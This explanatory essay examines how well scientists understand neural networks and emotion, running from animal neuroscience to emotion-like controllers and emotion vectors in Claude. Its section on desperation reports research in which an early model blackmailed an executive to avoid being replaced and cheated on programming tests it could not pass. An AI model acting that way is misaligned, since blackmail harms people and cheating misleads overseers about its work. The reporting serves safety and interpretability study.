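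Amodei also indicates how much remains unexplained. Anthropic's researchers look for features, combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept. They had found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3 per cent or less. They had traced far fewer circuits, the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. In one circuit, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

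Partial understanding can still be useful. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another test, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of these methods. Amodei expected researchers to be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. If he is right and ChatGPT, released in 2022, counts as the device, the lag will be between minus 8 and minus 13 years, though a full theory would take longer.

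Simon and colleagues see the beginnings of one. Part of their evidence is that simple laws describe how networks improve. In 2020, for example, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell by about 11 per cent each time they used ten times as much computing power, provided they also adjusted the model's size and data. Developers can use such a law to plan a large training run but, like Regnault's steam tables, it describes a pattern without explaining it.

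More evidence comes from theory that developers already use. The best step size for training a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that developers can tune a small network, which takes less compute, and transfer the results to a large one. Durand and Lesley similarly transferred measurements from model propellers to full-sized ones.

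Researchers can record every weight and signal in an artificial network, so Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle to explaining one is complexity, the same obstacle Allen and Greaves saw in the brain. Complexity has slowed efforts to explain these networks far more than efforts to build them.

Deep learning did draw on brain science, as a defender of Allen and Greaves could fairly point out. Its artificial neurons go back to a simplified model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, and Hubel and Wiesel's work shaped convolutional networks. But those borrowings fall far short of a deep understanding of cognition. Language models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can pick up regularities in how people think that no scientist has described. This helps explain how developers could build them without that understanding. It also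 suggests that their success may not carry over to abilities that leave little trace in text or other data.

AI systems have not surpassed people at everything, so Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045. LeCun thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are still needed, and he is working on one of them, a way for machines to predict events in terms of abstract descriptions instead of individual pixels. He may be right, but that is a problem for AI researchers, and he does not propose to wait for neuroscientists to find out how the brain solves it.

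The lack of understanding matters more for reliability. Simon and colleagues want a theory partly so that developers can spend less time tuning systems and give safety work a firmer basis. Amodei says companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use a model that nobody can explain, however accurate it is.

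## How far has science explained what emotions do?

Engineers who want emotion-like control could borrow from psychology, as Sutton and Barto did, but they would need an account of what an emotion does to behaviour. Researchers have had an outline of that account since the 1960s, but they still disagree about what an emotion is and where in the brain it happens. They also know far more about hunger and aggression in mice than about guilt in people.

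### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas people nearly always act from several motives at once. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon answered in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a theory of human behaviour in which emotion solves a problem of timing.

A mind that can attend to only a few things at once can queue its goals and finish one before starting the next, as long as nothing is urgent. A rabbit that finished its meal before responding to a hawk would soon be killed. Simon argued that such a mind needs an interrupt system with two parts. One part continuously monitors for urgent conditions while other work goes on, and the other sets the current activity aside when something urgent comes up.

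Three kinds of event can interrupt an activity: a sudden sight or sound, a bodily need such as hunger, and a memory or worrying thought. For hunger and thirst, Simon proposed that the drive rises with the hours since the animal last ate or drank, and interrupts once it passes a threshold. The drive generally rises faster for whatever the body stores less of. Suppose thirst rises by 5 units an hour and hunger by 2, and both interrupt at 20. An animal that ate and drank at dawn will stop to drink after four hours and to eat after ten.

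The theory also accounts for some familiar facts. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice the interruptions become rarer and the ride becomes less emotional. Other people provoke a lot of emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. Simon admitted that his theory probably didn't cover everything people call emotion, such as being deeply moved by music.

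### Part of the design or a side effect?

The philosopher Aaron Sloman accepted the need for something like Simon's interrupt but thought that emotions themselves might be by-products. Sloman and Croucher argued in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions, which Sloman called a misreading in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004). A robot with limited time in a fast-changing world would need "alarm" mechanisms that could quickly redirect its other activities, and these would make emotional states possible. The robot would not need the emotions themselves, just as a city needs roads and cars but not the traffic jams they make possible.

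Sloman found a similar mistake in an argument by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had observed that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and judgement. Damasio concluded that intelligence requires emotion, but the damage could have destroyed a third mechanism that both depend on.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, three researchers at IBM, disagreed with Sloman. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), they argued that designers should build in an emotion mechanism to coordinate the rest of the system. Without one, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between the system's parts and write a response to each. The researchers also pointed out that good moods help people learn and solve problems, which is hard to explain if emotions are only alarms or conflicts.

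The dispute matters less to a forecast than it might seem. Sloman's alarm evaluates a situation and redirects the rest of the system. If it puts the system into a state that changes its priorities, it meets the definition of emotion-like control, whatever Sloman would call it. If he is right, engineers who build capable machines for unpredictable places may produce emotional states without meaning to.

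Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), draw a more important distinction, between the expression of emotion, which helps animals communicate, and its role in organising behaviour. A machine could have either without the other, for example by smiling without any change in its priorities.

For the organising role, Arbib and Fellous suggest that an animal or robot might first choose a mode, such as feeding or fleeing, and then an action within it. A cat that decides to flee, for example, must then choose whether to climb a tree or run round it. If there are four modes with 25 actions each, choosing the mode first reduces the number of options to consider from 100 to 29 (4 + 25). But a hasty choice of mode can rule out the best action.

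In brains, chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, may help set the mode. A few small groups of cells release them across wide areas, where they change how other neurons respond. Arbib and Fellous compare this kind of signal to a scream, which contains almost no information about the danger but has a large effect on everyone who hears it.

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs gives a more detailed version of the control view. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes emotions as control states that fill the gap between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. He credits Simon with recognising that emotions take priority over other behaviour. Emotions also push an animal towards something or away from it, and reflexes share both of these features. Three more features distinguish emotions from reflexes:

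- They generalise. A bear, a gunman or a bad dream can all cause fear, and fear can make someone hide, run or fight. Only a tap below the knee causes a knee jerk.
- They vary in strength, as when anxiety grows into fear and then panic.
- They persist after the event that caused them.

Adolphs calls the full list provisional, but says these are the features someone would build into an artificial system to make emotions perform their function.

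### Does each emotion have its own circuit?

Some researchers expect each basic emotion to have its own region or network in the brain, inherited from earlier mammals. They usually propose the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, for fear and the insula, a fold of the cortex, for disgust. Others, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think the brain assembles each instance of an emotion from general processes. In their view, the brain registers the body's state as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or aroused, then interprets that state using past experience, the situation and words such as "anger". For example, a person might experience a racing heart as fear on a dark street but only as a symptom in a doctor's waiting room.

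In *The brain basis of emotion*, Lindquist, Wager, Barrett and colleagues (2012) tested the first view by pooling brain-imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness published between 1990 and 2007. A region dedicated to fear should be active whenever people experience fear, and only then. But every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, earlier reviews had found that the amygdala was usually active in studies of fear, but they too had found little sign that any region served a single emotion.

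This is good evidence against one large fear centre but weaker evidence against small, specialised circuits. Lindquist and colleagues looked for activity within 10 millimetres of each point in the brain. A sphere of that radius is about 4.2 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of the whole human hypothalamus, which sits at the base of the brain and regulates hunger, mating and aggression. In mice, the hypothalamic cells that drive mating lie very close to those that drive aggression. If the same is true in people, a scan could show the same region active in two emotions even though different cells were responsible.

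A later analysis partly supported both sides. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) fitted a statistical model to 148 imaging studies. The model correctly identified which of five emotions a study concerned 66 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for random guessing. So the emotions had different patterns of brain activity, but each pattern was spread over many regions.

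The best evidence for dedicated circuits comes from animals, because experimenters can switch cells on and off and see what changes. Adolphs describes a circuit for escape in mice. When a dark shape approaches overhead, cells in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, build up a signal of how close the threat is. Once that signal passes a threshold, cells in the neighbouring periaqueductal grey trigger a response, and the mouse runs or freezes depending on whether it has a safe place nearby. Simon proposed a similar mechanism for interruptions, one that monitors continuously and acts when a threshold is passed.

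A supporter of Barrett's view can reply that these experiments explain defensive behaviour, and that calling that behaviour fear is a further step. Frightened people may run, but they may also joke, pray or phone a lawyer, and no escape circuit explains what those responses have in common.

Adolphs answers that Barrett's theory is about concepts of emotion, whereas the animal circuits produce emotional states. His main example is S.M., a patient with no working amygdala on either side. She picked up snakes and spiders and did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. Yet she could describe what frightens people and how they behave when afraid, so she had the concept of fear without much of the state. However, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2013 that she panicked when she breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. This suggests that at least one kind of fear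 doesn't need the amygdala, which is what Barrett's side would expect.

*Why emotion research is stuck*, an essay in The Transmitter by the head of a laboratory, describes the field as still divided over what emotions are. It proposes a middle course, which is to study the internal models that animals build of their surroundings and use to infer danger. In one type of experiment, rodents first learn that two harmless signals go together. One signal is then paired with something unpleasant, and the rodents treat the other as a threat too, although nothing bad has ever followed it. The writer's laboratory traced this inference to the medial prefrontal cortex, which coordinates simpler learning in the amygdala.

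An engineer building a fear-like state for a machine doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, since the state could occupy one module or be spread across a whole network. The dispute matters more to someone trying to reproduce human guilt. If Barrett is right, guilt depends heavily on concepts people learn from their culture, so a perfect copy of the hypothalamus would not produce it.

### How hunger changes what a mouse does

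Adolphs doesn't count hunger as an emotion, because it is a response to the body's own condition rather than to something outside it. But hunger reorders priorities in much the same way, and neuroscientists know which cells to switch on to produce it. These cells, called AgRP neurons after a protein they release, are in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and become more active when a mouse goes without food.

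Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, showed that these neurons also affect aggression towards pups. Female mice that have never mated usually ignore pups or care for them. After a few hours without food, about 60 per cent attacked the pups, though they were no more likely than before to attack prey or adult mice. The researchers then gave the AgRP neurons a receptor that a drug could activate. Switching the neurons on made well-fed mice eat more and begin to attack pups. Switching them off in hungry mice greatly reduced the attacks.

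Different branches of these neurons had different effects. Half an hour of stimulating the branch to the medial preoptic area, which is involved in parental care, made every well-fed mouse attack pups. Stimulating the branch to another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat more but did not change how they treated pups.

Reproductive hormones affect how likely a hungry female mouse is to attack. Hunger made between 32 and 70 per cent of females aggressive, depending on the stage of their reproductive cycle, and the figure followed the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol. When the researchers removed the oestrogen receptor from cells in the preoptic area, every hungry mouse attacked, compared with a predicted 40 per cent. Removing the progesterone receptor instead cut the figure to 23 per cent, from a predicted 53. Neither change made fed mice attack.

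Cao and colleagues produced one of the most complete findings about emotions. They identified an input, the cells that respond to it, the place where it combines with a second input, and the effect on behaviour.

### Aggression that outlasts the fight

A male mouse that has just met an intruder is quicker to attack the next one. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (2017), a review, reports that activity in part of the hypothalamus also stays high for minutes after the first intruder has gone.

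Stimulating certain neurons in this area makes a mouse attack, and silencing them stops it from attacking. Yet few of these neurons are active only during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for a pattern across the whole group. They reused recordings from earlier studies, made with tiny microscopes mounted on the heads of six male mice, and fitted a model that reduced the activity to seven or eight underlying signals. Most of these faded quickly, but one faded very slowly. For a signal that fades at a steady rate:

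signal after t seconds = starting signal × e^(−t/τ)

The time constant, τ, is how long a signal takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. For the slow signal, τ was more than 50 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, this signal averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to show dominance and 0.82 while it attacked. Mice with longer time constants were more aggressive.

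The slow signal might have come from elsewhere in the brain, so Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested whether these neurons could sustain it themselves. To aim light at individual cells, the researchers had to hold the mouse's head still, so it couldn't fight. Largely the same neurons respond when a mouse watches other mice fight, so the mouse watched a fight instead. After the other mice had gone, the researchers stimulated the five cells that contributed most to the slow signal, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

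If pulses 20 seconds apart each add 1 to a signal with a time constant of 50 seconds, about 67 per cent of the signal remains when the next pulse arrives, so three pulses produce peaks of 1, 1.67 and 2.12. With a time constant of two seconds, every peak would be about 1. Recordings from eight mice showed the first pattern, with activity rising in steps and levelling off after the third pulse. When the researchers instead stimulated five cells that contributed to a fast signal, activity returned to its starting level after each pulse.

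This is strong evidence that cells in the hypothalamus can sustain a level of activity. It is weaker evidence that the level makes a mouse more aggressive, because the stimulation didn't obviously change the behaviour of mice that couldn't move their heads.

Researchers only partly understand how the cells sustain the signal. The cells excite one another, and Adolphs cites a 2024 experiment in which slow-acting neuropeptides helped to maintain the signal. Persistence is harder to explain in flies, even though researchers have a map of their brain wiring. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that briefly stimulating one type of neuron put female flies in an aggressive state that lasted for minutes, even though the neurons themselves soon went quiet. The researchers don't yet know which cells sustain that state.

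Not all drives work the same way. Nair and colleagues found no slow signal in the preoptic area while males were mating. Instead, many cells there responded to particular actions.

### Guilt and sympathy

Mice are much less useful for studying human social drives. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is most interested in these drives and hopes future machines can have something like them.

Guilt seems to require a person to recognise that they did something, that it harmed someone or broke a rule, and that they could have acted differently. Researchers have no accepted test for this in animals, so they can't look for the cells responsible by switching cells on and off. Outward signs of guilt are misleading. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten a forbidden treat.

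Brain imaging hasn't filled the gap. Adolphs describes a 2025 study in which people watched emotional films in a scanner. Their brain activity predicted fear, disgust and amusement well, but did not predict guilt, nostalgia or boredom. Guilt may still have a distinctive mechanism that the study missed. Watching a film may be a poor way to make someone feel guilty, since the viewer hasn't done anything wrong.

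Researchers have a little more evidence about sympathy. Arbib and Fellous report a suggestion that people understand others' feelings by simulating them with mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. But sympathy also includes wanting the other person to be better off, and a bully can recognise distress and enjoy it. The closest animal evidence on helping may come from prairie voles, which groom a familiar vole that has had a shock. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues stopped the grooming by blocking receptors for the hormone oxytocin in one part of the cortex. The experiment shows that consoling depends on oxytocin acting in that area, but it doesn't explain how the vole's brain turns another animal's distress into a reason to act.

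### What an engineer could specify now

Enough is known about fear and aggression to write a simple control rule. It needs a lasting level that evidence of danger raises, and thresholds at which behaviour changes. Using the same fading rule as before:

new level = old level × e^(−t/τ) + new evidence of danger

Suppose τ is 50 seconds and each shape in the sky adds 10 to the level. The animal stops feeding to watch when the level reaches 5, and runs when it reaches 15. After one shape, it watches for about 35 seconds and then goes back to feeding. If a second shape appears after 20 seconds, the level has fallen to 6.7, so the new shape raises it to 16.7 and the animal runs. A reflex would produce the same response to both shapes. A second input could shift the thresholds, much as hormones change the odds that a hungry mouse will attack. The numbers are invented, but an engineer could tune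 them by parameter variation.

The rule leaves out the evaluation, which is the harder part. Neuroscientists can say roughly how a mouse detects an approaching shadow, but they can't say in general how a brain decides that an unfamiliar situation is dangerous or that a remark is an insult. Engineers could try to train a system to make these judgements if they had examples or a score to train it with. They would also have to decide how several emotion-like states should compete, and the mouse experiments have covered only a few combinations.

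To copy the animal's own circuit, engineers would need to know which cells and chemicals sustain the state, and scientists still don't fully know this even in flies. Engineers who want only the same effect can store the state's level as a number in memory.

Researchers can't yet write even a simple rule for guilt. They would have to specify what raises guilt, which priorities it changes and what lowers it. Everyday experience suggests that apologizing or repairing the harm can relieve guilt, but nobody has found the signal by which the brain registers that someone has made amends.

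## Do machines already have emotion-like control?

Engineers have built controllers with lasting, emotion-like states for decades, and language models have acquired something similar without anyone designing it. A lasting state counts as emotion-like control only if it comes from an evaluation of the situation and changes the system's priorities, attention and actions.

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, met these conditions in a simple way. It had drives for company, stimulation and rest, and each drive grew stronger the longer it went unmet. When the drive for company was strong, the software gave more weight to skin-coloured areas of the camera image, so Kismet was more likely to look at a face. When the drive for stimulation was strong, the software gave more weight to bright colours, so Kismet was more likely to look at a toy. If someone waved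 a toy too close for too long, Kismet turned away.

Breazeal took ideas from studies of animal behaviour and of how infants interact with their carers, and she did not need to know which brain cells make a baby look for company.

### An agent that gets bored

Breazeal decided in advance which sights would satisfy each of Kismet's drives. In *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021), Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist in Frankfurt, proposed states general enough to apply to almost any activity. He was interested in how an agent with many possible goals should divide its time, since it can't calculate the best plan for its whole life.

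In his example, a program can play Go, play chess or join a chat. After each game, it labels a win as satisfying, especially if the game was complex. It labels the game as challenging if its chance of winning fell dangerously low at some point, and as boring if that chance stayed high throughout, say above 70 per cent. Programs such as AlphaZero already estimate their chance of winning from each position, so the same labels work for Go and chess.

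The designer gives the agent a "character", which is a target mix of experiences. The agent learns how often each activity produces each kind of experience, then divides its time to get as close to the target as it can. For example:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chess | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Target mix | 40% | 40% | 20% |

With these invented figures, the agent meets its target exactly by playing each game half the time. An agent with a target of 35, 50 and 15 per cent would play Go three quarters of the time. If no division of time matches the target, the agent chooses the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions.

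The agent can also react to a recent run of luck:

drive = target share − recent share

If weak opponents make six of the last ten games boring, the drive for boredom is 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points. The agent can correct this by choosing Go, which is rarely boring.

Gros gives the equations but does not report running the agent, and says detailed tests still have to be worked out. The design would change an agent's priorities and actions but not its attention, because boredom affects which game it plays next, not how it plays. The agent evaluates each game only after finishing it, so it has nothing like Simon's interrupt. The design imitates one effect of emotions, keeping an animal from spending all its time on one thing, and Gros does not claim that it matches any particular process in the brain.

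### A controller with needs and memories

Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, describes a controller that reacts from moment to moment. Borotschnig wanted to show that emotion-like control is possible without the features that major theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available throughout a system. In the main example, a simulated agent moves through a crowd and needs both company and independence. It has four kinds of state variable:

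| Variable | Range | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | −1 to 1 | Registers how far a need is from its target and pushes the agent to correct it |
| Valence | −1 to 1 | Marks the situation as good or bad |
| Intensity | 0 to 1 | Sets how strong that response is |
| Arousal | 0 to 1 | Sets how firmly the agent commits to one course |

The controller first sorts the scene into a category, such as "moderately crowded", and works out how well it meets each need. It then looks up similar past episodes. The memory returns only an average of how good or bad they were and which policies succeeded, something like a hunch. The controller combines the needs and the hunch into a score for each broad policy, such as seeking company, avoiding it, exploring, fleeing or resting. The scores become probabilities:

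probability of a policy = e^(score/T) ÷ sum of e^(score/T) for all policies

T gets smaller as arousal rises. Suppose seeking company scores 1, avoiding it 0.5 and resting 0. With T at 1, the agent seeks company 51 per cent of the time. With T at 0.25, it does so 87 per cent of the time, so an aroused agent chooses the highest-scoring option more consistently. The controller then picks a movement that fits the policy, checks whether the agent's needs are better met and stores the result. Arbib and Fellous suggested a similar sequence for animals.

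Borotschnig also describes an optional mood:

new mood = γ × old mood + (1 − γ) × current state

An event loses half its influence on the mood after about 7 steps when γ is 0.9, and after about 69 steps when γ is 0.99. The slow signal that Nair and colleagues found in the mouse hypothalamus fades the same way.

Borotschnig published a worked example and computer code, but no measurements of whether an agent does better with these states than without them. In the basic version, the emotional variables also don't affect attention. The agent categorises the scene and searches its memory without using them, so it notices the same things whether it is alarmed or calm. Kismet shows that a designer could make emotion influence attention.

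The controller comes closer to the second grade of replication than Gros's agent does, because it copies an organisation that psychologists have proposed for emotion. But nobody knows whether brains are organised this way, and the designer chose most of the links between needs, feelings and policies by hand. Braitenberg's vehicles would not meet Borotschnig's definition, which requires both needs and a memory of past episodes.

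Other researchers have measured narrower systems. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews a route planner for robots in which an emotional state changes how fast a robot moves and how close it goes to things. Its speeds and completion times differed significantly from those of a planner without emotions, but that doesn't show they were better. The paper also describes a memory system that groups records by emotional similarity. The system scored 51 per cent on one test and 89 per cent on another, against 46 and 80 for a version without the emotional information. However, both tests involved recognising people's emotions, where such information is likely to help anyway.

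### Sutskever on emotions and value

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described a man who had lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might mean that evolution built emotions to work like a value function or to adjust one.

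A value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its present situation. Temporal-difference learning trains this estimate. A chess program with a value function can detect a blunder as soon as it loses its queen, before the game ends. Sutskever said developers could train systems without a value function, but more slowly. He also argued that emotions are fairly simple and that this may be why they are useful in so many situations.

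The man's case is weak evidence about what emotions do because, as Sloman objected to Damasio, the damage may have impaired more than his emotions. A value function alone also doesn't meet the definition of emotion-like control. A chess program's estimates help it choose moves, but the program's only priority is still to win. Gros's agent shows what else is needed, because it uses the program's estimates to decide whether a game was boring, and the boredom then changes what the agent does next.

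If Sutskever is right, programmers have had a basic version of the machinery since Samuel's draughts program of 1959, but they lack an account of what people value. Sutskever said he did not know how evolution made people care about their social standing, which no sense organ detects directly.

### 171 emotion words in Claude

There was reason to expect emotional states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in September 2025, even though its developers didn't write any into it. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing what the writer feels helps the model predict the text. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and it may use what it learned about people to fill in the parts of that role the developers didn't specify.

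Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these representations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each word, which makes about 205,000 stories. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. Then they calculated:

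emotion vector = average activation in stories about that emotion − average across all the emotions

To reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion, they also removed the patterns that explained half of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user tells Claude they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose becomes life-threatening, the "afraid" vector grows more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more, yet a "terrified" vector is more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user isn't frightened, so the vector seems to reflect an evaluation of the danger.

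The vectors also predict what Claude is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts for which they expected Claude's reply to express a different emotion from the user's. The vectors' activity during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity just before it, and 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message. There is therefore a state between the evaluation and the behaviour, as the definition requires.

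To find out whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

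To test whether the vectors cause the preferences or only correlate with them, the researchers then used what they call steering. They added an emotion vector to Claude's activations while it processed half of the activities, and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against a rival would now win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

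They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had been correlated with Claude's preferences, the more adding it changed those preferences (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence that the particular emotion matters, because a general disturbance of the network would not produce this pattern. But the added vectors were large, about half the typical size of the activations, so the effects in ordinary use may be much smaller.

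### Desperation and blackmail

The same vectors affected how often Claude misbehaved. In one test, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. The "desperate" vector became very active as Claude considered how little time it had left and chose blackmail. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

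The summary gives no blackmail rates after steering. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, say that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and that steering in the other direction reduced it to 0. Anthropic, however, describes steering with each vector separately, so the direction of the effect is better established than its exact size. Anthropic also says that the released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail.

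Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because Claude hesitated less.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when Claude considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Strengthening "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. Weakening "calm" increased cheating as much as strengthening "desperate" did, but it also filled Claude's written reasoning with outbursts in capital letters, whereas with "desperate" strengthened the reasoning sometimes looked composed. Because a control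 state can affect behaviour without showing in what the model writes, there is a practical reason to measure it directly.

### Does the state reorganise anything?

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion at Harvard and Stanford, argue that these results fall short of functional emotion. They say functional emotion involves interpreting a situation and then reorganising how the system deals with it, and doesn't require feelings, a face or a body. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode.

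They find partial support for interpretation, since Claude's vectors respond to context. But they think that a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because brain-imaging studies have found that the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Averaging the activations from 1,200 stories about fear produces a single fear vector however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence doesn't show that fear always looks the same inside Claude. The evidence from brains is also disputed, and the hypothalamic cells that keep a mouse aggressive do produce a fairly consistent signal.

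Their objection about reorganisation is stronger. They describe the evidence as mixed, but in detail they conclude that Claude's emotion vectors do not narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or shift its motivation. They think the vectors influence the output as any other part of the context would. They add that the computation for each token has a fixed structure, so emotions can't reconfigure it.

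A fixed structure doesn't rule out reorganisation, since a brain's wiring hardly changes during a fright either. In a network like Claude, "attention" means how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token, and this depends on the activations. A strong "desperate" vector could therefore change which parts of an email matter most in later layers. Researchers could check whether it concentrates attention on threats and deadlines, and whether Claude writes less reasoning before it acts, which would be the nearest equivalent of a faster decision. Changes in what Claude chooses, and in how often it resorts to blackmail, are at least some evidence that its priorities have changed.

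The most important limitation, which Sofroniew and colleagues had already acknowledged, is that they found no evidence that Claude's assistant character has an emotional state that persists in the network's activity. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model can still keep track of an emotion by drawing on its representations of earlier tokens. In the programming tasks, the record of failed attempts was still in the model's context, so the model could have worked out again at each step how badly things were going. A mouse doesn't need such a record, because its hypothalamus stays active after an intruder has left.

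Zare (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Zare considers the causal effect of the vectors well supported, but finds no demonstration that they change attention, memory and readiness to act in a coordinated way. Zare suggests modeling better tests on the experiment in which Vinograd and colleagues stimulated the mouse hypothalamus. In a version for Claude, researchers might add the "desperate" vector for a few tokens, stop, and measure how long it stays active while the text remains neutral.

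### Evidence from other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for similar states in smaller models that anyone can download. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, the oldest of which was a version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. The effect is hard to compare between models because the measured change in activation ranged from 16 to 7,591, and the paper attributes much of that range to the geometry of each model's activations. It is also weaker evidence to show that adding an emotion's vector increases that emotion's activation than to show that it changes what a model chooses.

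Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used a stricter control. They extracted vectors for eight emotions from two small models, then removed everything along those directions while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. As the control, they removed random directions, matching the overall size of the change. Removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 1.1 in the other. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

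Yet a simple classifier using only the emotion directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90 per cent of the time, so the models contained far more emotional information than they seemed to depend on. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. Judging tweets is a much easier task than deciding whether to blackmail someone, so these results do not contradict those from Claude, but they are a good reason to repeat the Claude experiments with the same kind of control.

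The experiment that comes closest to testing for a lasting reorganisation used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run than the other two, which pay $50. In an earlier study of people, players in a happy mood improved sharply at the start, while those in a sad mood improved more gradually.

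In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then play the game. On average, emotion did not significantly change how the models played. In some settings, however, anger made them less sensitive to penalties and, early in the game, could make them settle on a few decks too soon.

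These results support Goldenberg and Gross more strongly than the blackmail results do, because a fear or anger that reorganised the whole system should show up over 100 decisions. But the models were much smaller than Claude, and Ho and colleagues induced the emotions with text instead of steering. They checked whether this had worked by having the same models rate their own emotions, which may show only that a model can recognise the kind of scene it has written. The effect of a single scene could also fade as the record of wins and losses grows.

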